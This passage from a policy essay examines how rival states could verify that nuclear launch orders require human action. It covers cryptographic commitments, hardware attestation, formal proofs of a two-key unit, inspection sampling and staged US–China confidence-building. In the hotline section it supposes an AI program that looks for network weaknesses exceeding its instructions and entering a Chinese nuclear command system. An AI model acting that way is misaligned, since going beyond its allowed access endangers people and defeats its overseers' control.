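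The experiment involved no plutonium or uranium, and used one neutron energy and one viewing angle. The protocol also needs at least one warhead that the inspector already believes is genuine. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the inspector could choose one from a missile in service.

Researchers at MIT have since developed another version that places a filter of unknown composition in the neutron beam to scramble the measurement before it reaches the detector. They simulated it in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* and demonstrated it in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. Kowitt and colleagues use such a filter with their analogue circuit, and report that researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have built on this work, so there is at least some technical interest in Beijing. But no treaty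 has used a zero-knowledge test. The 2023 paper *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* proposes analysing encrypted measurements with a neural network, and acknowledges that decades of research have not produced a fully worked-out best protocol.

### What changes when the object is a program

Warheads have mass and emit radiation, but algorithms "lack isotopic signatures", as Andrew Fishberg points out in a chapter of Ahmed, Badu and colleagues' *On the Horizon* (2025). Fujimoto and Benz add that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements inspectors used on missiles, because nobody can yet look inside a neural network and reliably predict what harm it might do.

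Their objection is much weaker against the claim that no valid launch order can be produced without a person. To check this claim, an inspector can examine the mechanism that turns a decision into a valid order, without having to understand the AI in the warning system. That mechanism can be small and follow fixed rules.

Four methods could help an inspector check a hypothetical authorisation unit, a simple computer that adds the code that makes a launch order valid, but only after two people have turned two keys. Real command systems may divide the work quite differently.

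### Committing to the approved software

A cryptographic commitment is a short code computed from a file. The code does not reveal what the file contains, but if anyone later changes the file, the code will no longer match it. One common method produces a 64-character code for a file of any length, and changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different code.

The host would add a long random number to the approved program, compute the code from both, and give only the code to the inspector. Without the random number, a rival could guess at the program, compute the code for each guess and look for a match. On a later visit, a reader would copy the program from the unit, add the same random number and compute the code again. If the two codes matched, the program in the unit would be the one the host had committed to.

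That reader would see the whole program, so it would have to be an information barrier, with the problems of trust that brings. It would be simpler for the host to keep the launch codes, which have to be secret, in a separate memory. The program that checks for two keys doesn't need to be secret, so the host could then show it to everyone, and the inspector could read every line.

The commitment also has to cover the program's settings. If a settings file sets how long the program waits for a key, somebody could change the wait from "forever" to "five minutes" without changing the program itself.

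Arms control researchers have proposed cryptographic escrow for treaty declarations, and *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) is a recent paper in the same field. A state could use the same idea for launch software, making a cryptographic commitment to each new version and revealing the file years later if a dispute arose. The commitment would show that the file had not changed, but not that it was safe or that any computer was running it.

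### Hardware that reports what it runs

Attestation addresses the last of these gaps. A chip inside the computer holds a secret key that never leaves the chip. When the computer starts, the chip computes a code for each piece of software before it runs. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the codes. The inspector then checks the signature and compares the codes with the host's commitment. Because the number is new each time, the host can't reuse an old answer. Cloud companies use this method to show customers that a server is running the program they asked for.

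Two nuclear rivals would not trust a chip's maker the way a cloud company's customers generally do. If the host supplied the chip, the inspector would suspect that the host had kept a copy of its key and could use it to sign anything. The host would never put a rival's chip in its launch equipment. The two sides could instead buy ordinary chips on the open market and let the inspector choose at random which to install and which to take home and dismantle. Philippe and colleagues use the same method with their bubble detectors. This would make large-scale deception harder, but the inspector still could not examine the installed chip in detail.

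The host could avoid much of this difficulty by building the human step into hardware instead of software. If the unit's power passed through two key switches in series, the unit would run only when both were closed. An inspector could check the switches with a simple meter, an approach similar to the analogue circuit with 500 parts. The inspector would still have to check that the unit had no battery or second power supply.

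### A missing or one-way link

If a government keeps its warning computers separate from its launch equipment, a foreign inspector would need a way to check the separation without exposing the network map.

Covers could help here, as they did with missiles. The host would declare that a cabinet has, for example, four cables: power, two key switches and one output. It would cover everything except the sockets, and the inspector would count the sockets. Without seeing the circuit boards, the inspector would learn that there is no fifth cable. Radio would need a separate safeguard, perhaps a metal enclosure that blocks signals.

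Some equipment may need to report its condition to the outside, which it can do through a one-way link. In an optical version, one end has only a light source and the other only a light sensor, so data cannot travel back. For launch equipment, the link would have to point outwards, so that status reports could leave but commands could not enter. An inspector can check such a link more easily than a software firewall because its direction depends on which parts are present, not on how they are configured.

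Separation can never be complete, because launch equipment must receive orders through at least one input. The inspector needs to know that a person controls that input.

### A proof that the program refuses

Testing can show that a program refused in every case someone tried, but it can't cover every possible input. A ten-character message has about 10²⁴ possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 40 million years. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input without trying each one.

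The engineers first write down exactly what the program must do, known as the specification. For the authorisation unit, it might be:

> In every possible run, the unit releases an order only if both key inputs were on at some point during the previous ten seconds.

They then prove that the program always meets the specification, and a second program, called a proof checker, checks every step of the proof. People have done this for software much more complicated than a two-key program. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, covers the binary code that the processor runs. Users therefore don't have to trust the tools that translated the programmers' code into binary, although the proof still rests on some assumptions.

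The main obstacle used to be labor. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The guarantees are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points written for testing, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Claude mostly proved that programs would not crash, which is different from proving that they obey a rule about people. But a program that waits for two keys should be far smaller than most of those libraries.

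Faster proofs would also help with maintenance. If each proof took years, the host would have to either install security updates without a proof or keep running an outdated program. If AI can produce proofs in days, the host could supply a new one with each version.

Neither government would have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, which is important if the AI is American and the reader is Chinese. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. The checker is a small program, and each government could write and run its own.

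The specification is harder to get right. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) warns that a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification, and that choosing these has become the bottleneck now that proofs take little effort to produce. The authorisation unit's specification, for example, mentions inputs from two key switches but not people, because a program can detect only electrical signals. No proof about software can rule out a motor turning the keys or a timer connected to the wires. An inspector has to see the switches, follow their wires and confirm that the switches are far enough apart to need two people.

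Glaser, Barak and Goldston note that any mathematical proof can be converted into a zero-knowledge one. In principle, a host could therefore show that the program behind its commitment meets the specification without revealing the code or the original proof. That may be very demanding for a real program, and publishing the code seems more practical for a unit this simple.

### Three ways to defeat the checks

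Each method has three problems: the host may have another path to launch, change the system after the visit, or present a decoy for inspection.

| Method | Another path to launch | Change after the visit | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Misses it | Exposes it at the next comparison, if the change is still there | Misses it: the right file may be on a computer that controls nothing |
| Attestation | Misses it | Exposes it at the next report, if the chip is honest | Identifies the chip but not what it is connected to |
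| Missing or one-way link | Excludes only the connections that inspectors can examine | Needs seals and repeat visits | Helps if inspectors can follow the wires to a launcher they chose |
| Proof | Covers only paths through the proved program | Applies to one version only | Misses it |

Decoys are probably the easiest of the three to deal with. Kowitt and colleagues describe how inspectors could gain confidence that a reference warhead is genuine by taking it from a randomly chosen deployed weapon. Inspectors could choose an authorisation unit the same way. They would pick a launch site, and the host would remove the secret codes from its unit, install a spare in its place, and carry the chosen unit to a test room while the inspectors kept it in sight. The inspectors would then check that turning one key does nothing and that turning both lights a lamp. The host would have to design its units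 so that crews could remove the codes safely, and it might refuse to let foreigners near a working launch site.

Changes made after the visit are harder to guard against. New START required the host to freeze the base within an hour, which is too little time to hide a missile but may be enough to restore an approved program. The host could make changes slower by storing the program in memory that nobody can rewrite, inside a case with the inspectors' seals on it. A technician would then have to break a seal to change the program. That would not stop a state that had decided to cheat, but inspectors would find the broken seal on their next visit, unless a crisis prevented that visit.

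None of the methods rules out another path for launch orders, such as an undeclared unit. New START had a similar gap, since Russia could in theory have hidden a missile. But one hidden missile would hardly have changed the balance between two forces of well over a thousand warheads each, and the United States only needed to detect cheating large enough to matter. By contrast, a single hidden device that can issue valid orders would make the whole country's claim of human control false.

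Panda argues, with some justification, that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. A rival that demanded proof that no secret device exists anywhere would never sign an agreement. Even without that proof, a rival might value a check that forced a cheating state to build, staff and hide a second launch system, since that is much more work than editing one file.

### How many sites to visit

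Inspectors cannot open every unit, so they would have to sample. Suppose a state has 45 launch sites, has secretly altered the units at 3 of them, and lets inspectors visit 10 chosen at random. The inspectors miss the cheating only if all 3 altered sites are among the 35 they do not visit. The chance of that is

35/45 × 34/44 × 33/43 ≈ 0.46.

So the chance of visiting at least one altered site is about 54%. The result depends heavily on how many sites the state has altered:

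| Altered sites out of 45 | Chance of visiting at least one in 10 visits | Chance in 24 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 53% |
| 3 | 54% | 91% |
| 10 | 94% | Over 99% |

These figures assume that the inspectors always recognise an altered unit when they open one. If they recognise it only half the time, the 54% falls to about 30%. Inspecting a new random 10 sites each year raises the chance of finding at least one of the 3 altered sites from 54% to 79% after two years and 90% after three, provided that the change stays in place.

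New START allowed a comparable number of visits. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts up to 18 inspections a year for 35 Russian facilities, 10 at bases with deployed weapons and 8 at other places. If each visit had gone to a different facility, inspectors would have had a 90% chance of reaching at least one of 3 suspicious ones within a year. A state that accepted New START could hardly say that 10 visits are too many, but it could object that these visits would involve much more sensitive equipment.

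These calculations assume that the change is at the launch sites. If it is instead in one central computer that composes the order and sends it to all 45 sites, inspectors could open every unit at every launch site without finding it. Adding that computer to the inspection list as a 46th site would give 10 random visits only a 22% chance of reaching it. The inspectors would have to insist on opening it every time, and it is probably the place a host would least like them to see.

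A state could avoid this problem by placing the human step that inspectors check at the launch sites. If no missile can fire until two people there turn keys, the state would have to alter the sites as well as the central computer to launch without a person. The more sites it altered, the more likely a random visit would be to find one. American land-based missiles already need crews to turn keys.

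This arrangement would confirm only the weaker version of the launch-order claim, because the crews could not tell a central computer's false order from a real one. The inspectors would need access to the command centre to confirm that a person must act before a valid order exists.

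## Building an arrangement between rivals, with a US–China example

Before American and Chinese inspectors could watch each other's officers turn a launch key, the two governments would have to agree on which key to look at and what turning it would prove. They are a long way from such an agreement. But the United States and Russia shared sensitive nuclear information while they distrusted each other, and three of their projects suggest how Washington and Beijing could begin.

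### Two bomb tests in 1988

The first project grew out of an old argument about inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert. The inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they would also have given each side a chance to spy. Later that year the two governments settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal.

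In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They then spent more than a decade arguing about how to measure the explosions. The Americans preferred to run a cable down a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The Soviets preferred distant seismometers, which did not require foreigners at a test site.

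In 1988 they tried both methods on real bombs. The United States exploded one in Nevada on 17 August and the Soviet Union another at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each side sent a team to the other's test site and measured both explosions with its own equipment. The two governments also told each other the power of five earlier tests, so that their seismologists could calibrate their instruments. They kept the bombs' designs secret, and safeguards on the cables were meant to stop the visitors from picking up signals that could reveal them.

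The experiments ended the deadlock. In 1990 the two governments signed new rules that allowed on-site measurement of the largest tests. The 1974 treaty came into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

This is the most encouraging of the three precedents, but both sides already agreed on what they were measuring. Whether an explosion exceeds 150 kilotons does not depend on what either government thinks of the other. Washington and Beijing have no comparable threshold for human control, so they would need to do more work on definitions before a joint experiment could settle anything.

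### The Colorado centre, 1999–2000

In late 1999, many people feared that computers that stored the year as two digits would fail on 1 January. An early-warning system that failed could go blank or report an attack that was not happening. The Pentagon therefore set up a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, where about 20 Russian officers worked shifts alongside American officers from late December to mid-January. They watched reports of missile launches from American sensors and had telephone lines to Moscow.

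The Americans showed processed reports but kept back the raw data, which could have revealed how well their satellites worked. Most of the information went from the Americans to the Russians. During those weeks, American sensors detected Russian forces firing short-range missiles into Chechnya, and nobody mistook the launches for an attack on the United States. The centre then closed as planned.

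Relations were poor at the time. Russia had broken off the preparations that spring in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. It returned to them in September, probably because the two sides faced a shared danger with a fixed date.

### The centre that never opened

In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to create a permanent version in Moscow, the Joint Data Exchange Center. This time both sides would contribute, with American and Russian officers sitting together and exchanging reports of missile and space launches soon after their own systems detected them. The reports would include the time, the area, the general type of missile and its direction, but neither side would have to hand over raw sensor data.

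The centre was supposed to open within about a year, but it never did. Officials could not agree on whether Russia could tax the American equipment or who would be liable for accidents, and the two governments were also quarrelling over missile defence. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev revived the plan in 2009, but that attempt also failed.

The project stalled over tax and liability, even though both presidents had signed and neither country had to reveal much or invent anything new. Those disputes may have been an excuse for governments that had lost interest. Only the temporary centre, which had a deadline, opened, and this is a reason for Washington and Beijing to prefer short trials with fixed dates to new permanent institutions.

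### Where official talks stand

In May 2026, the presidents of the United States and China agreed in Beijing to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Nuclear officers would not normally compare procedures at trade talks.

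After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the White House reported that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would set up a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council described an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both versions. It explains that SI means AI, a term Trump dislikes, so the two governments are probably describing the same channel. It is unclear whether a fault in an ordinary missile-warning program would count as an incident, because neither quoted version defines the term.

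In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that lower the risk of accidental war by making rivals more transparent to each other and helping them communicate. China's account of the September summit also included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control", which is broader than the Biden–Xi sentence but does not mention nuclear weapons.

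The next session was due in November. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would use the dialogue there to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). It is unclear whether the session took place or whether the channel is working yet.

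Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handle economic relations, prepared the September announcement. They meet often, but neither is responsible for missile warning. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that China's foreign ministry has put AI in the department that also handles nuclear arms control, while the US government spreads the subject across several agencies. Before the Beijing summit, CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, urged Donald Trump to move talks on AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. Doing so would probably do more for human control than another statement from the two presidents.

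Talks among more than two powers are at an even earlier stage. The nuclear-weapon states consulted one another in the autumn, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, as Hilotin (2026) reported in *'No winners in nuclear war'*. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) confirmed in December that the three countries intend to hold those talks. It is unclear whether they will discuss human control of launch decisions.

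*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that rivals may find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear forces than on other AI or nuclear questions. An agreement about launch decisions would not require China to stop building missiles or the United States to slow its AI companies, which are the demands each government finds hardest to accept.

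### What could come first, and what later

The table shows one possible order of steps for a US–China arrangement. Each step requires a little more than the last, and a government could stop at any point without having revealed how its launch system works.

| Step | What each side gives | What it can keep back | What the rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Glossary | Its own definition of each agreed term | Everything about its forces | A way to recognise a broken promise |
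| 2. Doctrine | Written rules on who decides and which tasks are closed to AI | War plans and targets | A text to hold the other side to |
| 3. Briefings | An officer's account of the steps that people perform | Software, codes and locations | Answers to follow-up questions |
| 4. Notice of major changes | The date and general type of a change | How the new system works | Grounds for complaint if a change comes to light that nobody announced |
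| 5. Malfunction channel | A prompt message that a system has failed | The cause of the failure | Time to think before reacting |
| 6. Observed exercises | A view of officers handling a simulated alert | Real warning data | Some evidence that people can check and refuse |
| 7. Joint technical trial | Engineers and a device built for the trial | Real launch equipment | A measured chance of catching a cheat |

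The glossary is partly written. Brookings, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's security centre have convened experts from both countries since October 2019. According to Brookings (2025), they had met 11 times by January 2025, in third countries or online. The Americans published Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, and the Chinese experts published companion glossaries. Both sets are interim, and official policy would override them. Separate glossaries are useful at this stage because readers can see where the two sides define terms differently.

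In September 2026 two members of the group, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published separate proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. As Baptista and Chen summarise them, Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. Jiang also proposes red lines under which AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack the other side's nuclear command systems. Sisson argues that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on nuclear command systems or other strategically important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

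Jiang has identified the right problem, but "meaningful" would be a hard word to start with after more than ten years of argument about it at the United Nations. Terms such as "launch order", "warning assessment" and "malfunction" would be easier, and the two sides will need to agree on "malfunction" soon if they want their incident channel to work.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests that states begin with voluntary exchanges of their national principles for human control. The United States already publishes its pledge, so Beijing would gain little from receiving it. It would be fairer for the two governments to answer each other's written questions on the same day. Beijing could ask whether anything changed in practice when Washington dropped the words "all actions critical to", and Washington could ask which "relevant weapons systems" China's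 2025 white paper covers.

Officers could then brief each other on the steps that remain under human control. They could ask whether, as the European Leadership Network recommends, decision-makers know when AI has produced an assessment, can challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Saltini has proposed that officials discuss the principle of human control while unofficial experts discuss practical ways to ensure oversight. She has also proposed that the nuclear powers stop using high-risk AI models in nuclear command until they agree on how to assess the risks. The United States and China would find a halt much harder to accept than a briefing, since each would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

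The officers could discuss national fail-safe reviews. NTI (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary of a 2025 meeting on China, offers the American review of 1990–92 as a possible template. Most of that review's recommendations are still classified, but the reviewers also considered steps that countries could take together. The summary suggests that unofficial experts could first agree on joint recommendations and then pass them to their governments. NTI reported in November 2026 that former senior American officials and its own experts had met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss accidental, mistaken and unauthorised nuclear use.

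Missile launch notifications are a precedent for giving notice of major software changes. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to tell each other before they test-launched long-range missiles, and China and Russia signed a similar agreement in 2009. A rival can easily detect an unannounced launch but would probably miss a new warning program that was installed quietly. Software notices would still have some use, because a government that had promised to report changes would have to explain its silence if its rival learned of an unreported one from a leak or a defector. The notices could be as short as "we have begun using machine learning to rank missile warnings".

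### A telephone that somebody answers

The malfunction channel is the step closest to existing, and it could save lives even if it verified nothing. If an American AI program that looks for weaknesses in foreign networks exceeded its instructions and entered a Chinese nuclear command system, Chinese officers would have little time to decide whether Washington had ordered an attack. A message that the intrusion was an accident, and that the Americans were shutting the program down, might stop them from responding as if a war had begun.

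The difficulty is getting Chinese officials to answer, which a better telephone would not solve. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, notes that Chinese officials did not take American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She thinks officials in Beijing will not talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

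A short list of messages might. The leaders could approve them in advance, so that a duty officer could send or acknowledge one without asking anybody:

- We have detected a malfunction in one of our systems.
- The activity you may be seeing is not authorised.
- We are investigating and will send another message within 30 minutes.

The European Leadership Network recommends testing hotlines regularly. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. A monthly hotline test would follow the network's recommendation, help build that habit, and show whether anyone in the other capital was on duty.

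An attacker could send a false message to gain time. The receiving side should therefore treat a message as a reason to look again, and should not switch anything off because of it. A state might hesitate to admit a real fault because that would reveal a weakness to its rival. A promise not to ask about the cause would make it a little easier to be honest.

### Watching, then trying to cheat

In an observed exercise, visitors would watch officers respond to invented warning data in a training room. The organisers would plant an error in the AI's assessment and see whether the officers caught it by checking another source. The Colorado centre shows that rival officers can sit in front of the same screen without learning how the sensors work. The host would choose its best people, so the exercise would show that officers could reject a bad assessment, but not that they would in a crisis.

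For the last step, engineers from both countries could test the authorisation unit, which releases a launch order only after two people turn keys. They would build one for the trial in a third country, using ordinary parts. The two teams would then take turns secretly adding a timer, a second input or a hidden battery, or leaving the unit alone, while the other team inspected it and judged whether it had been altered. After enough rounds, both governments would know how often inspectors detected tampering and how often they reported it in an unaltered unit. These trials could begin years before either government was ready to open a real launch site.

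Panda and McKeon propose a similar expert verification exchange for AI agreements in general. They advise preparing the technical work now, even if the political opportunity seems unlikely. The 1988 experiments support this advice. They went ahead quickly once the politicians were willing, partly because scientists had been arguing about the cable and the seismometers for years and knew what they wanted to try.

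The order in the table is not strict, and the two governments have already announced the fifth step without finishing the first. That does little harm as long as someone soon decides what counts as an incident. Starting a joint trial without the definitions would be more serious, because the two teams could complete a working inspection without agreeing on what it had shown.

Other nuclear states could join later. The European Leadership Network wants the five recognised powers to develop a common agenda on human control, messages about incidents, and the treatment of AI assessments in warning systems. An article from Tsinghua CISS suggests that China and the United States should encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle. Britain and France had made a broader promise two years before Lima, so they might reasonably ask Beijing to adopt theirs.

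### How much a passed test is worth

Some invented numbers show what each side should conclude from a test. Suppose Washington is 90% confident that Beijing is keeping its pledge. An honest state would pass the test 95% of the time, since inspections sometimes go wrong. A state that was cheating would pass 60% of the time. If Beijing passes, Washington's confidence should rise to

0.9 × 0.95 ÷ (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60) ≈ 93%.

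If the test were harder to fool, and a cheating state passed only 20% of the time, the result would be

0.9 × 0.95 ÷ (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20) ≈ 98%.

The next table adds what happens after a failure, and what a more suspicious government should think if it began at 50%.

| | Begins at 90%, rival passes | Begins at 90%, rival fails | Begins at 50%, rival passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test: a cheat passes 60% of the time | 93% | 53% | 61% |
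| Strong test: a cheat passes 20% of the time | 98% | 36% | 83% |

Passing the weak test barely raises the probability that the rival is honest, while failing either test lowers it a great deal. Even so, after one failure of the weak test, the rival would still be slightly more likely than not to be honest. If the two governments treated any failure as proof of cheating, they would end their arrangement over what might easily be an inspector's mistake. They would need to agree in advance to hold a second test after a failure.

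Repeating a weak test helps only up to a point. If Beijing passed four weak tests in a row and the results were independent, Washington's confidence would reach about 98%, the same as after one strong test. But the results would probably not be independent. A state that fooled the first inspection with a decoy could use the same decoy in the next three, so four passes would be little better evidence than one. Four different tests would be better than the same test repeated. Even an honest state would pass all four only about 81% of the time.

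The early steps in the arrangement barely test a state's honesty, since a cheating state could sign a glossary or send a well-written doctrine as easily as an honest one. They are still worth taking because the later tests depend on them.

### Signs that the arrangement is failing

An arrangement like this would probably fade rather than collapse. Governments rarely announce that they have lost interest, and the Moscow centre stayed on the agenda for years after progress had stopped. Most early signs of fading have an innocent explanation, so each side would need a way to find out more before accusing the other.

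| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers a test message in the agreed time | A technical fault or a sick officer | A second test the same week, without warning |
| A briefing repeats last year's text | Nothing has changed | A question about a change that is already public |
| Trade officials attend in place of nuclear officers | A reorganisation | A request for a named officer by a set date |
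| Notices arrive only after press reports | A leak that was faster than the paperwork | A comparison of dates over several notices |
| Visas, taxes or liability keep delaying a visit | Ordinary bureaucracy | A deadline from both leaders |
| Every test ends in a pass | Both sides are honest | A trial with a planted violation |

The last sign is that inspectors never find a violation, which is the easiest to overlook because it looks like success. If they also miss violations planted to test them, the inspections are too weak, and earlier passes are little evidence of compliance.

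A sudden refusal during a crisis would be more alarming than any of these. But it would be hard to interpret, because a government that feared an attack would have good reason to keep foreigners away from its command posts, whether or not it had automated anything. The two sides could agree in peacetime that visits may stop in a crisis but the malfunction channel must stay open. Losing that channel too would then be a much clearer signal.

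### Could weak measures do harm?

The main worry about starting small is that leaders will overstate what a small measure achieves, as Clinton did with the 1994 detargeting pledge. A US president could easily describe a glossary and a telephone line as proof that China will never automate a launch.

With the invented numbers, there is a 6.6% chance that a rival that passes the weak test is cheating. A government that mistook the weak test for the strong one would put the chance at 2.3%, underestimating the danger by a factor of nearly three. If it then cancelled a satellite or relaxed a safeguard that it would otherwise have kept, the test would have made it less safe. A cheating state could also learn from friendly visits what inspectors look for, and several years of pleasant meetings could give both governments an excuse not to attempt anything harder.

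But waiting for a strong test means having nothing in the meantime, possibly for decades. Some small measures are useful whether or not the rival is honest. An American message that a warning satellite has failed would help China even if Washington were breaking its pledge, because neither country wants a war that starts by mistake. The expert talks have continued under three US administrations, which Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes to mutual interest rather than trust. The European Leadership Network adds that confidence-building measures can proceed alongside treaty negotiations and establish practices that a future agreement could build on.

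The case for starting small is stronger, provided that neither side changes its forces because of the first five steps. Those steps can reduce misunderstandings, but they offer almost no evidence about whether a machine could launch a missile. The two governments could reduce the risk of overselling the steps by stating in each joint announcement what the measure does not show, although politicians dislike doing so. They could also set a date for the technical trial at the beginning, perhaps three years ahead. If the engineers had still not met by that date, both sides would know that they had only a hotline and an annual meeting, which would be worth keeping but should not be called verification.
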